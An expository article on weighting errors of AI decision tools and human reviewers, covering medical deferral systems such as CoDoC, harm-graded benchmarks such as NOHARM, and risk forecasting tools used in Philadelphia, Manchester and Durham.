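CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) learns a rule from past cases for when to accept a diagnostic AI's verdict and when to send the case to clinicians, who read it without AI. The rule uses the AI's confidence score, and CoDoC never processes the image. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues presented the system in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; final version in Nature Medicine, 2023). They designed it to work with an AI that a hospital has bought and cannot alter.

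To train CoDoC, a hospital needs the AI's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true diagnosis for each patient in a set of past cases. CoDoC estimates how the scores are distributed among sick and healthy patients whom the clinicians judged rightly or wrongly. It then leaves the decision to clinicians when a patient's score falls in a range where they do better than the AI. Because cancers are rare (the training set for British mammograms had 243), the researchers smoothed these estimates so that a few unusual patients could not determine the rule.

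The user chooses a weight λ for sensitivity, leaving 1 − λ for specificity. This implies a cost ratio of

k = λ/(1 − λ) × (1 − π)/π,

where π is the base rate. In the British test data, 414 of 25,856 women had cancer, so giving sensitivity and specificity equal weight amounts to setting k at about 61. Clinicians' time does not enter the formula.

The table converts the published rates for these women into counts. In British double reading, a third opinion may settle disagreements.

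| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 145 | 1,552 |
| Standard double reading | 134 | 992 |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce false alarms | 131 | 789 |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce misses | 120 | 1,247 |

Both CoDoC settings produce fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the AI alone. This is better evidence for involving people than most of the studies so far provide, because no change in the AI's threshold could reduce both. The first setting also produces fewer misses and false alarms than standard double reading, with about 1.4 fewer readings per woman. The second setting has a lower error cost than the first when k exceeds about 41.

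The researchers also tested a version that hands cases to a single radiologist and needs only 0.15 readings per woman. They describe its accuracy as superior to that of double reading. By the published rates, it makes about 102 fewer false alarms but misses 13 more cancers, so double reading has the lower cost-weighted error when k exceeds 8. Counting each reading as 0.02 false alarms raises that threshold to about 80. The claim of superiority therefore holds only for someone who gives fairly little weight to a missed cancer or a lot to radiologists' time.

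Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of them. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the AI's confidence score could have produced a significant improvement.

All of these results come from past readings. The radiologists whose verdicts were used for the deferred cases did not know that an AI had declined to decide. The calculation therefore assumes that knowing this would not have changed their verdicts, which Jabbour and colleagues later questioned. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical. Hospitals might make the assumption more realistic by mixing deferred cases into the ordinary reading list without marking them.

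Later work favours a similar approach. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled studies of different ways to use AI and concluded that triage, in which the AI's score determines how much human reading a mammogram gets, halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection. The MASAI trial used this kind of triage. Replacing the second radiologist with an AI may save less time, because it can move the work to the meetings held to settle disagreements.

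### Why rare errors get past reviewers

A better AI leaves fewer errors for a reviewer to find, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in 2013 by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a US screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Some of the difference may be because they knew the session was a test and were more careful.

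Part of the effect is rational for a person who wants to make few mistakes. By the threshold formula, evidence justifies acting when it is more than (1 − π)/(k × π) times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. If misses and false alarms count equally (k = 1), the threshold is 1 when half the patients are sick and 99 when 1% are. A reviewer who forgets that misses are worse than false alarms will therefore dismiss almost everything when disease is rare.

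*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports a series of experiments in which people matched photographs of faces, with mismatches made rare in some of them. Performance fell steeply whenever the AI's prediction was wrong. Mistakes had no consequences for the participants, so they may have agreed with the AI more readily than people would at work.

The second difficulty is motivating people to check the AI carefully. Bastani and Cachon, economists of business operations at the Wharton School, describe a "human-AI contracting paradox" in which an employer must pay more for careful checking as the AI becomes more reliable. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists an employer's possible responses, including relying on the AI alone and deliberately choosing a less reliable one.

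Suppose a careful check takes $1 worth of a reviewer's effort and catches 80% of the AI's errors, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct result. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 (1/0.08) to make checking worth the effort. That minimum rises to $125 at an error rate of 1% and $1,250 at 0.1%. The employer pays the bonus on nearly every case, since nearly every result is correct even without checking.

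This can make a worthwhile check too expensive to buy. At an error rate of 1%, a check prevents 0.008 errors on average, so it is worth $1 of effort if an error costs more than $125. But the employer has to pay about $125 to get that effort, which makes sense only if an error costs more than about $15,600. At an error rate of 0.1%, an error would have to cost more than about $1.6 million.

More elaborate bonuses do not solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any scheme that rewards only the accuracy of the results, the payment needed grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. In the most general case, it may grow with the logarithm of 1/error rate, which is much slower than in the example.

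These models assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort, which is too cynical about most doctors, but there is some evidence of the behaviour they describe. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time, accepted its choice more often and were less accurate than those with the worse one. However, Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that the nurses in their study failed because the AI's estimate changed how they thought about the patient, not because they tried less hard. If so, paying them to try harder would not have helped much.

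### Planted errors and independent reading

Yin and colleagues propose planting test cases. In a small share of cases, where the employer already knows the right answer, it replaces the AI's output with a wrong one. It pays a bonus only for catching these planted errors. If 5% of cases are planted, the reviewer in the example will check carefully for a bonus of $25, since 0.05 × 0.8 × $25 = $1. The bonuses average $1 per case however accurate the AI is, and the employer also pays to prepare the planted cases.

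Planted cases should also weaken the low-prevalence effect, because reviewers would see an error in at least one case in 20. They would let a hospital measure how many of the AI's errors its staff catch. The method works only if reviewers cannot recognise a planted case without checking it, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes. They support the idea with proofs and simulations but did not test it on people. A hospital would have to use past patients' cases or make sure that nobody acted on a planted error.

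The other common proposal is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's output. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that this reduces overreliance on wrong advice. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a possible counterexample, a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case on to the other. The two findings may be compatible, because a hand-off differs from two independent readings.

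Independent reading also takes more human time, because a clinician has to work through every case in full. With the review cost of 0.15 used above and k = 20, it would have to prevent about one miss for every 133 patients to offset that cost, if it left the number of false alarms unchanged. Few screening programmes could prevent that many misses, but a hospital ward where many patients are seriously ill might.

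## Medical AI errors graded by harm

A single cost ratio gives every miss the same weight, whether a doctor overlooks a heart attack or a sinus infection. And once an AI system writes a whole treatment plan or report, one answer can contain several errors of very different seriousness. Researchers therefore grade each error as mild, moderate or severe, give each grade a weight, and add up:

harm per case = (w₁ × mild errors + w₂ × moderate errors + w₃ × severe errors) / cases.

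The two-outcome expected cost is the simplest version, with a weight of k for misses and 1 for false alarms.

### How NOHARM grades a treatment plan

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) tests medical advice from AI systems. To build it, Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) started with 4,356 questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford Health Care. They chose ten cases in each of ten specialties and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists from different hospitals had to approve each case and its recommended answer. They also picked ten variants of each case that change details such as the medical history but not the right advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

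Eight language models then proposed good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a plan should include the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means recommending the action is an error of commission. These errors resemble misses and false alarms, respectively, but either kind can be mild, moderate or severe.

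In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, and its plan contained no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication, which the paper presents as the weaker answer.

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians graded it severe. Otherwise it drops a grade, so the count of severe errors is conservative. If each physician recognised a truly severe error 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would recognise it only 51% of the time (0.8³).

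A language model checks which of the listed actions each plan contains, and its matches agreed closely with physicians' own. This is easier than judging harm from scratch, because the physicians have already graded every action. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which absolute scores from different language models hardly agreed. But the NOHARM grader often counts an action as omitted when a plan implies it without stating it.

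### How often AI plans contain severe errors

Wu and colleagues report results for 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Following the best system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

For comparison, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Doing nothing can cause harm only by omission, so a plan could leave out something essential in that same 37%. If four-fifths of the worst system's failures were omissions, it left out something essential in about half of those cases. These figures measure potential harm in a selected set of difficult cases, on the assumption that a doctor follows the plan without adding anything.

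The test is also smaller than it looks. Results on different versions of the same case are strongly correlated, at between 0.5 and 0.85, so each extra version adds little information. With 11 versions per case, the usual correction is

effective number of tasks = 1,100 / (1 + 10 × correlation),

which gives between 116 and 183. A severe-error rate of 2.9% is then uncertain by 2 or 3 percentage points in either direction. The researchers found no significant differences between the four clinical tools. Two companies nevertheless claim first place, AMBOSS on its own website and Doximity in a post by its head of medical AI, Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*.

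As a group, the clinical tools did better than the leading general models. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that researchers at NYU Langone found the opposite, with three general models beating two clinical tools on 100 questions from physicians. Their graders also scored clarity, so the two studies measured somewhat different things.

*MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a test by the company Cortico, scored 20 models, including newer ones, on 900 synthetic cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 73.5, though the test could not distinguish it from the next four models. The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at −116.6, which was worse than a policy of escalating every patient.

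### Severity in AI-written radiology reports

Radiology researchers face a similar problem when they score AI-drafted reports. In an example from *ReEvalMed* (2025), describing a mildly enlarged heart as severely enlarged is a significant error, while changing "severe" to "moderate-to-severe" is an insignificant one. Both get the severity wrong, but only the first is likely to change what a doctor does.

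GREEN, a widely used score, relies on a language model to compare the AI's report with a radiologist's. The instructions for that model, which *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces, ask for separate counts of significant and insignificant errors in six categories, including false findings, missed findings and wrong locations. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors).

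GREEN gives insignificant errors a weight of 0 and all significant errors the same weight. A report with six matched findings, two significant errors and three insignificant ones scores 6/8, or 0.75, however dangerous the two significant errors are. Even this crude grading helps, since *RadEval* (2025) found GREEN the most reliable single score for tracking radiologists' counts of significant errors. Across all reports, ROUGE, which measures how many words two texts share, had no statistically significant relationship with those counts.

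*CRIMSON* (2026) gives more weight to errors with worse clinical consequences. Its developers tested it on 50 cases in which six radiologists had marked the errors. The severity-weighted total agreed with the radiologists' count of significant errors better than an unweighted count did. But the radiologists' count didn't weight those errors by severity, so the result doesn't show that the weights are right.

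A better test would need radiologists to agree on severity, and they often do not. For *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists graded the risk posed by AI-written reports and chose the same grade for only 55%. Their weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.45. In *RadMatch* (2026), an AI rewrote radiology reports and planted errors, all meant to be clinically significant. Radiologists logged 1,582 errors in the rewritten reports but rated only 29% of them significant. They also disagreed more about which errors were significant than about which errors existed.

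NOHARM reports much higher agreement among its physicians, with a concordance of 95.5%. Three ratings of whether an action was appropriate counted as concordant if they fell within three neighbouring points on the scale, such as 7, 8 and 9. The figure does not measure agreement on the severity of harm, and Wu and colleagues describe judgements of severe harm as inherently noisy.

### Two sets of weights, two rankings

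NOHARM weights mild, moderate and severe errors in the ratio 1:8:24, so regrading an error from moderate to severe triples its weight. The weights can change a score greatly. Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions, and omitting one would do mild harm for four of them, moderate harm for two and severe harm for one. A plan that omits only the severe-harm action covers six of the seven actions, or 86%, but by weight it covers 20 of 44, or 45%.

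Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose the lowest at which small changes hardly altered the ranking of models. Small disagreements about the weights therefore have little effect on the ranking. But they did not derive the ratio between the weights from how much worse a severe error is for a patient, and someone could reasonably hold that each grade is ten times as bad as the one below it. The table compares the two weightings for two invented systems, with errors per 1,000 cases.

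| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Total harm at 1:8:24 | Total harm at 1:10:100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 200 | 60 | 10 | 920 | 1,800 |
| System B | 150 | 30 | 18 | 822 | 2,250 |

System B does better than System A with NOHARM's weights, but worse with the steeper weights. If a moderate error counts as 8 mild ones, the ranking changes when a severe error counts as about 36 mild ones.

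One response is to publish the number of errors of each grade and let readers apply their own weights. Sometimes the counts settle the matter without any weights. The total can be rewritten as

w₁ × all errors + (w₂ − w₁) × (moderate + severe) + (w₃ − w₂) × severe.

A system does less harm than another, under any weights that rise with severity, if it makes fewer errors overall, fewer that are at least moderate and fewer that are severe. System B makes fewer errors overall (198 against 270) and fewer that are at least moderate (48 against 70), but more that are severe. To judge which system does less harm, readers therefore still have to decide how much worse a severe error is than a milder one.

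A hospital could instead set a ceiling on severe errors and choose the system below it that does the least other harm. A ceiling of 15 per 1,000 would rule out System B. This rule is easy to explain and prevents many small improvements from offsetting a few severe errors. It also implies a trade-off between severe and lesser errors. Choosing A over B prevents 8 severe errors but adds 50 mild and 30 moderate ones, which is equivalent to adding 36 mild errors for each severe error prevented.

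The ceiling has to cover both harmful recommendations and omissions. A system that never recommended anything would meet a ceiling on harmful recommendations alone. The cardiologist Eric Topol, quoted by Lazarus (2026) in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, wants omissions "brought as close to zero as possible". A system could achieve that by recommending nearly everything, so a ceiling on omissions alone would be just as easy to game.

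A ceiling on the rate of severe errors is also hard to verify. If a system makes no severe errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n. A hospital would therefore need about 300 cases without a severe error to show that the rate is below 1%, and more if any severe errors occurred.

The remaining option is to report results across a range of weights, as a decision curve does for different values of k. For the two invented systems, the most useful figure to report would be the switching point of 36. A reader then only has to decide whether a severe error is more or less than 36 times as bad as a mild one, which is easier than choosing an exact weight.

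Publishing the counts is the best starting point because anyone can use them to apply a ceiling or try a range of weights, and no one can recover the counts from a single weighted score. A ceiling makes sense when a hospital has to decide whether to use a system at all, if it has tested enough cases.

### What physicians add to AI-written plans

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 through a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The main measure was a severity-weighted F1 score,

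F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision falls when a plan includes harmful actions, and recall is the weighted share of appropriate actions that the plan includes. Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still lower than many AI systems alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same ranking on average in cases where AI alone outperformed humans alone.

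Physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 messages per case, and they often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. They also thought of appropriate actions that it had not suggested. The researchers calculated that if physicians had added every GPT-5.4 recommendation to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. Combining plans this way, like letting doctors add to an AI's positive findings but not delete them, guards only against omissions, which make up most of the AI systems' severe errors.

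The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the physicians. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may not think to write down. Language models also proposed the actions on the scoring list, so a useful action that only a physician would have thought of may earn no credit. F1 is a composite, so it can rise even if the number of severe errors does not fall.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested an arrangement closer to the usual idea of human oversight. A restricted version of Google's conversational system AMIE interviewed patients in 60 simulated scenarios. It could not give individual medical advice, and instead drafted notes, a diagnosis and a plan for a physician to review. Two groups of clinicians, one of primary care physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same job under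 the same rules. After review, AMIE's notes and messages received higher ratings than either group's, and its drafts led to better decisions.

However, a physician reviewed the work in all three groups, so the comparison shows that AMIE wrote better drafts than the clinicians but not whether the review removed severe errors. Reviewers also depend on what the interview covered. AMIE drew out all the warning symptoms in 64% of cases, compared with 40% and 52% for the two clinician groups. In the other 36%, the reviewer might never learn of a dangerous symptom.

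Aidoc's comparison of chest X-ray reports also doesn't show what physicians contribute, because it has no figures for unreviewed AI drafts. Researchers would have to grade the errors in each AI draft before and after a physician edits it. With each error weighted by its grade, review is worthwhile if the errors physicians remove outweigh those they introduce by enough to justify the cost of their time.

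NOHARM's error rates allow a rough estimate of how much harm physician review prevents. Suppose that a physician catches half of the severe errors, introduces none and leaves errors of other grades unchanged, and that each affected case contains one severe error. With a severe weight of 24, reviewing the worst system's plans prevents harm equivalent to about 3 mild errors per case (24 × 0.246 / 2). For the best system, the figure is 0.35, or 1.45 with a severe weight of 100. For a hospital with one of the better systems, review is therefore worthwhile only if severe errors have a high weight or the review is quick.

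The assumption that physicians catch half the errors may be optimistic. Reviewers tend to overlook rare errors, and a physician reading a plan can see a dangerous drug in it but may not notice that something is missing. This strengthens the case for having physicians write their own plan before reading the AI's, despite the extra time.

A second AI is a cheaper reviewer than a physician. Wu and colleagues found that having one model revise another's plan could raise the F1 score if the final reviewer was a strong model. Models scored 2.6 percentage points higher when reviewing a different model's work than when reviewing their own. If a hospital can easily add a second model, it should judge a physician's review by how much the review improves on the two models together.

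### Utah's prescribing pilot

Hospitals often must have a person review AI-assisted decisions. Lazarus reports that US states passed more than a dozen laws on AI in health care in 2026, most of which require a person to approve such decisions before they reach a patient. Utah is testing a looser arrangement. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the state approved a one-year pilot in October 2026 in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

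*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which physician review becomes lighter in three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, they check the AI's decisions after it makes them, and from then on they check only a weekly sample.

These stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians found no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3% after the first 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The pilot's main protection against severe harm is therefore the short list of treatments, which limits the damage a wrong prescription can do. The list gives less protection against omissions, such as failing to recognise a more serious skin disease that looks like acne.

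## Domestic violence forecasts in Philadelphia

Most of the medical studies assigned costs to the errors of AI systems that already existed. Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, sets the costs before training the system. He asks officials how much worse one error is than the other, then trains a forecasting tool to weight the errors accordingly. Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016), in *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence*, summarise a study in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies that used this method to forecast which defendants police would arrest again for domestic violence.

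### The forecast at arraignment

An arraignment is a short hearing soon after an arrest. A magistrate reads the charges and decides whether to release the defendant until the next court date, sometimes on bond or with conditions. Federal law allows the magistrate to consider the danger to the public, so the decision involves a forecast, usually made quickly from little information.

Berk and colleagues do not name the city they studied, but its probation department had used similar forecasts for more than five years. This fits Philadelphia, where Berk's tool went into service in 2009, according to *Black Box Justice* (Popp, 2017). The data covered more than 28,000 domestic violence arraignments between January 2007 and October 2011, according to the university magazine Omnia, with a follow-up period that ended in October 2013. The 35 inputs included age, gender, criminal record and where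 the defendant lived.

The tool forecasts one of three outcomes within two years of release: an arrest for domestic violence that injured someone, an arrest for domestic violence without injury, or no such arrest. Many incidents never lead to an arrest, so some people counted as false alarms did become violent again.

### Training with a cost ratio

The tool is a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree sorts a defendant by a series of questions, such as whether they have more than two earlier charges for violence, and then votes for one outcome. The outcome with the most votes is the forecast. Training selects each tree's questions using a different random sample of past cases, and the designer can build in a cost ratio by changing what those samples contain.

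Suppose that the samples contain k times as many reoffenders, relative to everyone else, as the real population does. A group of defendants whose real odds of reoffending are p/(1 − p) then has odds of k × p/(1 − p) in the samples. If the forest estimates these odds well, its vote goes against them when

k × p/(1 − p) > 1, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + k).

This is the cost-minimising threshold derived earlier, reached by altering the training data instead of the cut-off. With three outcomes, each pair can have its own ratio. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) gives an example in which forecasting no arrest for someone whom police later arrest for violence is five times as bad as the reverse, but forecasting a nonviolent arrest for that person is twice as bad as its reverse.

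*Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports forecasts with and without this adjustment. The researchers forecast which domestic abuse calls to police in Greater Manchester, England, would lead to a report of injury or a sexual offence between the same two people within a year. About 12% did. A forest trained on criminal records with equal error costs missed 1,823 of the 1,917 such cases in the test data. When the researchers aimed for 10 false alarms per missed case, the forest missed 587, but false alarms rose from 96 to 5,984.

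### False alarms for each miss avoided

Berk and Grogger's team check whether a tool has met its target by dividing its false alarms by its misses. That ratio can differ greatly from the number of false alarms per miss avoided, as the table shows. Misses avoided are counted relative to flagging nobody, so each reoffender the tool flags is one miss avoided.

| Forecast | Target ratio | False alarms | Misses | Misses avoided | False alarms per miss | False alarms per miss avoided |
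|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder or attempted murder by people on probation or parole, Philadelphia | 10 | 1,764 | 185 | 137 | 9.5 | 12.9 |
| Violent crime after release at arraignment | 8 | 11,246 | 1,527 | 1,975 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Domestic abuse, Manchester | 5 | 4,204 | 839 | 1,078 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Domestic abuse, Manchester | 10 | 5,984 | 587 | 1,330 | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| Domestic abuse, Manchester | 15 | 7,002 | 466 | 1,451 | 15.0 | 4.8 |

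The second row comes from *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (2021), which covers the same decision as the domestic violence study but a wider range of violent crime. Its tool raised 5.7 false alarms for each miss avoided. Because that is below k = 8, the total error cost is 16% lower than if the tool had flagged nobody.

The murder forecasts also did poorly by the same standard. Philadelphia's probation department had set the cost ratio at 10, and the tool seemed close to that target because it produced 9.5 false alarms per miss. Seed (2009), in *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, objected that a cost ratio measures how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, not how many false alarms occur per miss. When each miss is counted as ten false alarms (k = 10), the tool's errors were equivalent to 3,614 false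 alarms, compared with 3,220 for flagging nobody. Officials who thought a missed murder was ten times as bad as a false alarm should therefore have preferred no tool.

Seed suspected that a ratio of 10 was too low for murder, and the department's use of the forecasts supports him. He took a false alarm to mean holding someone in prison unnecessarily, but according to Popp, the department used the tool to decide how closely to supervise people in the community. Extra visits to a probation officer do much less harm than prison, so a ratio far above 10 would be reasonable.

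In Manchester, too, meeting the target does not give the lowest cost. Raising the target from 10 to 15 avoids 121 more misses and adds 1,018 false alarms, or 8.4 for each miss avoided. Someone whose k is 10 should therefore prefer the forest that the researchers built with a target of 15. The difference in total cost is under 2%, but officials choosing a setting would do better to look at these trade-offs than at the target, because they can say whether they would accept eight more false alarms to prevent one more assault.

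### A simulated policy

About 90% of the domestic violence tool's forecasts of no arrest were correct. Under existing practice, police rearrested about 20% of released defendants for domestic violence within two years. Berk and colleagues estimate that if magistrates released only defendants with a forecast of no arrest, that rate might fall to 10%, which might avert well over 1,000 arrests a year.

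These are calculations from past cases. PhillyVoice's *Computers could help stop domestic violence, Penn study finds* (2016) reported that no court had used the tool for a real decision, although Route Fifty's *Using machine learning to reduce domestic violence* (2016) reported that it had "prevented" the incidents. Because of selective labels, the data also cannot show how the people magistrates detained would have behaved if released.

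Re-arrests among released defendants can fall because fewer people are released. Suppose police would re-arrest 20 of 100 defendants. If the tool clears 50 defendants and is right about 90% of those, it misses five reoffenders and flags the other 15, along with 35 people who would not have been re-arrested. That is 2.3 false alarms for each miss avoided. If it clears only 30 with the same accuracy, the ratio rises to 3.1. The ratio cannot exceed 4, the result of detaining everyone, so on these numbers the policy reduces weighted error for anyone whose k is above 4.

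The number of people detained still matters a great deal, and the published estimates are hard to reconcile on this point. The data contain about 5,800 arraignments a year, so a 20% re-arrest rate would mean fewer than 1,200 re-arrested defendants. To avert more than 1,000 arrests, the tool would have to flag about 70% of defendants, unless many were arrested repeatedly or the data covered only part of the city's caseload. Yet Berk told PhillyVoice that the tool would put fewer people in jail. The estimate of averted arrests also seems to assume that no flagged defendant would reoffend for two years, but pretrial detention often ends much sooner.

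Berk and colleagues intended the forecasts to supplement a magistrate's judgement, but they say it is unknown how magistrates would use them. Grogger and colleagues cite Berk's view that people should override such a forecast only when they have information the tool lacks, such as a credible threat against the victim. The Philadelphia data did not record whether a defendant had a job or a drug problem, so a magistrate who learned this at the hearing might catch some of the tool's misses, though the study did not test this.

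Evidence on unaided judgement comes from Manchester, where officers question the victim and then grade the risk. They graded as high risk 215 of the 1,917 cases that led to further violence, and raised 1,165 false alarms. A random forest that flagged about as many cases identified 456 of the 1,917 and raised 932 false alarms, so its cost-weighted error was lower at every k. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the officers, because a high-risk grade brings the victim protection, and if that protection prevents violence, a correct grade is counted as a false alarm.

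### HART in Durham

Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used a tool with a built-in ratio. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which it developed with the University of Cambridge, forecast whether a person in custody would commit a serious offence, a lesser offence or none in the next two years. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) describes HART as a random forest of 509 trees trained on 104,000 custody events.

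Senior officers helped to choose the ratio before training. They considered a "dangerous error", in which the tool rates a future serious offender's risk too low, worse than a "cautious error", in which it rates an offender's risk too high. The trained tool made about two cautious errors for each dangerous one. This is again a ratio of error counts, so k cannot be inferred from it. Cautious errors also had consequences, because the force used HART in a programme that offered moderate-risk offenders an alternative to prosecution.

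Geoffrey Barnes, a co-author of the Philadelphia study, later compared HART's forecasts with those of custody officers for the same people. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports preliminary results. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. Among people who returned to custody for a serious offence, HART had rated 89.8% as high risk and the officers 81.2%. HART therefore made about 10 severe misses per 100 serious offenders and the officers about 19, a much larger difference than in overall accuracy. The report gives no separate count of false alarms, so it is unclear whether HART caught those extra offenders by raising more of them. It also does not measure how well officers did with HART's help.

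Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refining and updating it to satisfy ethical and legal oversight. The error costs above don't include this kind of expense.

### Where the ratio should come from

*Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) found that most justice systems never state which error is worse, or by how much. According to *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets*, officials usually agree on a ratio quickly when researchers ask for one. Their quick agreement may only show that they face similar pressures. An official's career can end if a released defendant kills someone, but nobody can identify which detained defendants would have done no harm.

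The ratios also vary widely between decisions. The next table includes one that officials responsible for arraignments chose provisionally, from *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019), and one from *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) that treats a false alarm as twice as bad as a miss. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) uses the ratio of 8 as an illustration and describes it as consistent with many stakeholders' priorities.

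| Source of the ratio | k | Risk above which to act |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia's probation department, for murder | 10 | 9% |
| Illustration for violent crime after release | 8 | 11% |
| Arraignment officials, provisional | 1 | 50% |
| Illustration for failure to appear in court | 0.5 | 67% |
| Blackstone's maxim | 0.1 | 91% |

The last row comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that makes one false alarm as bad as ten misses, a court should detain only people who are more than 91% likely to offend.

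Blackstone was writing about guilt for a past crime, while a forecast concerns a future one. The maxim's defenders can reply that a defendant awaiting trial is legally innocent, and that jail feels the same whatever the law calls it. Domestic violence is a hard case for them because, as Sorenson told Omnia, the danger is to the same victim, so the harm from a mistaken release falls on a particular person whom the court can name.

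Cost-benefit analysis is meant to replace such intuitions with estimates of what detention does. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) takes figures for the costs and benefits of detention from work by Baughman, counting a correct detention as a net gain and an unnecessary one as a loss. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami assigned to stricter or more lenient bail judges. They found that detention led to more guilty pleas and less employment, with no net effect on future crime. If detention prevents crimes before trial but causes as many later, avoiding a miss is worth less than it appears at the hearing.

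### Days in jail against being a victim

Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Because each person compared both harms, we can use their answers to calculate k.

Let J be the number of days in jail that someone considers as bad as suffering the crime, and D the number of days the defendant would be detained. Assume for simplicity that each day is equally bad. Detention costs D whether or not the defendant would have offended, while release costs J with probability p. Detention therefore does less harm only if

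p × J > D, which is the same as p > D/J.

The net harm of a miss is J − D, because release spares the defendant D days in jail. The harm of a false alarm is D, so the ratio of the two is k = J/D − 1.

If a person thinks an assault is as bad as 30 days in jail (an invented figure), k is 9 for a three-day detention, close to the ratios that officials choose for violence. It falls to 1 for 15 days and 0.5 for 20 days, when the false alarm is the worse error. Beyond 30 days k is negative, so even releasing someone certain to commit the assault does less harm than detaining them.

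Whether a miss is worse than a false alarm, as is usually assumed, therefore depends on how long the detention lasts and how bad people think jail is. In the arraignment forecasts with a target of 8, 15% of the people the tool flagged were later arrested for a violent crime. On the invented scale, that risk would justify at most four or five days in jail on average.

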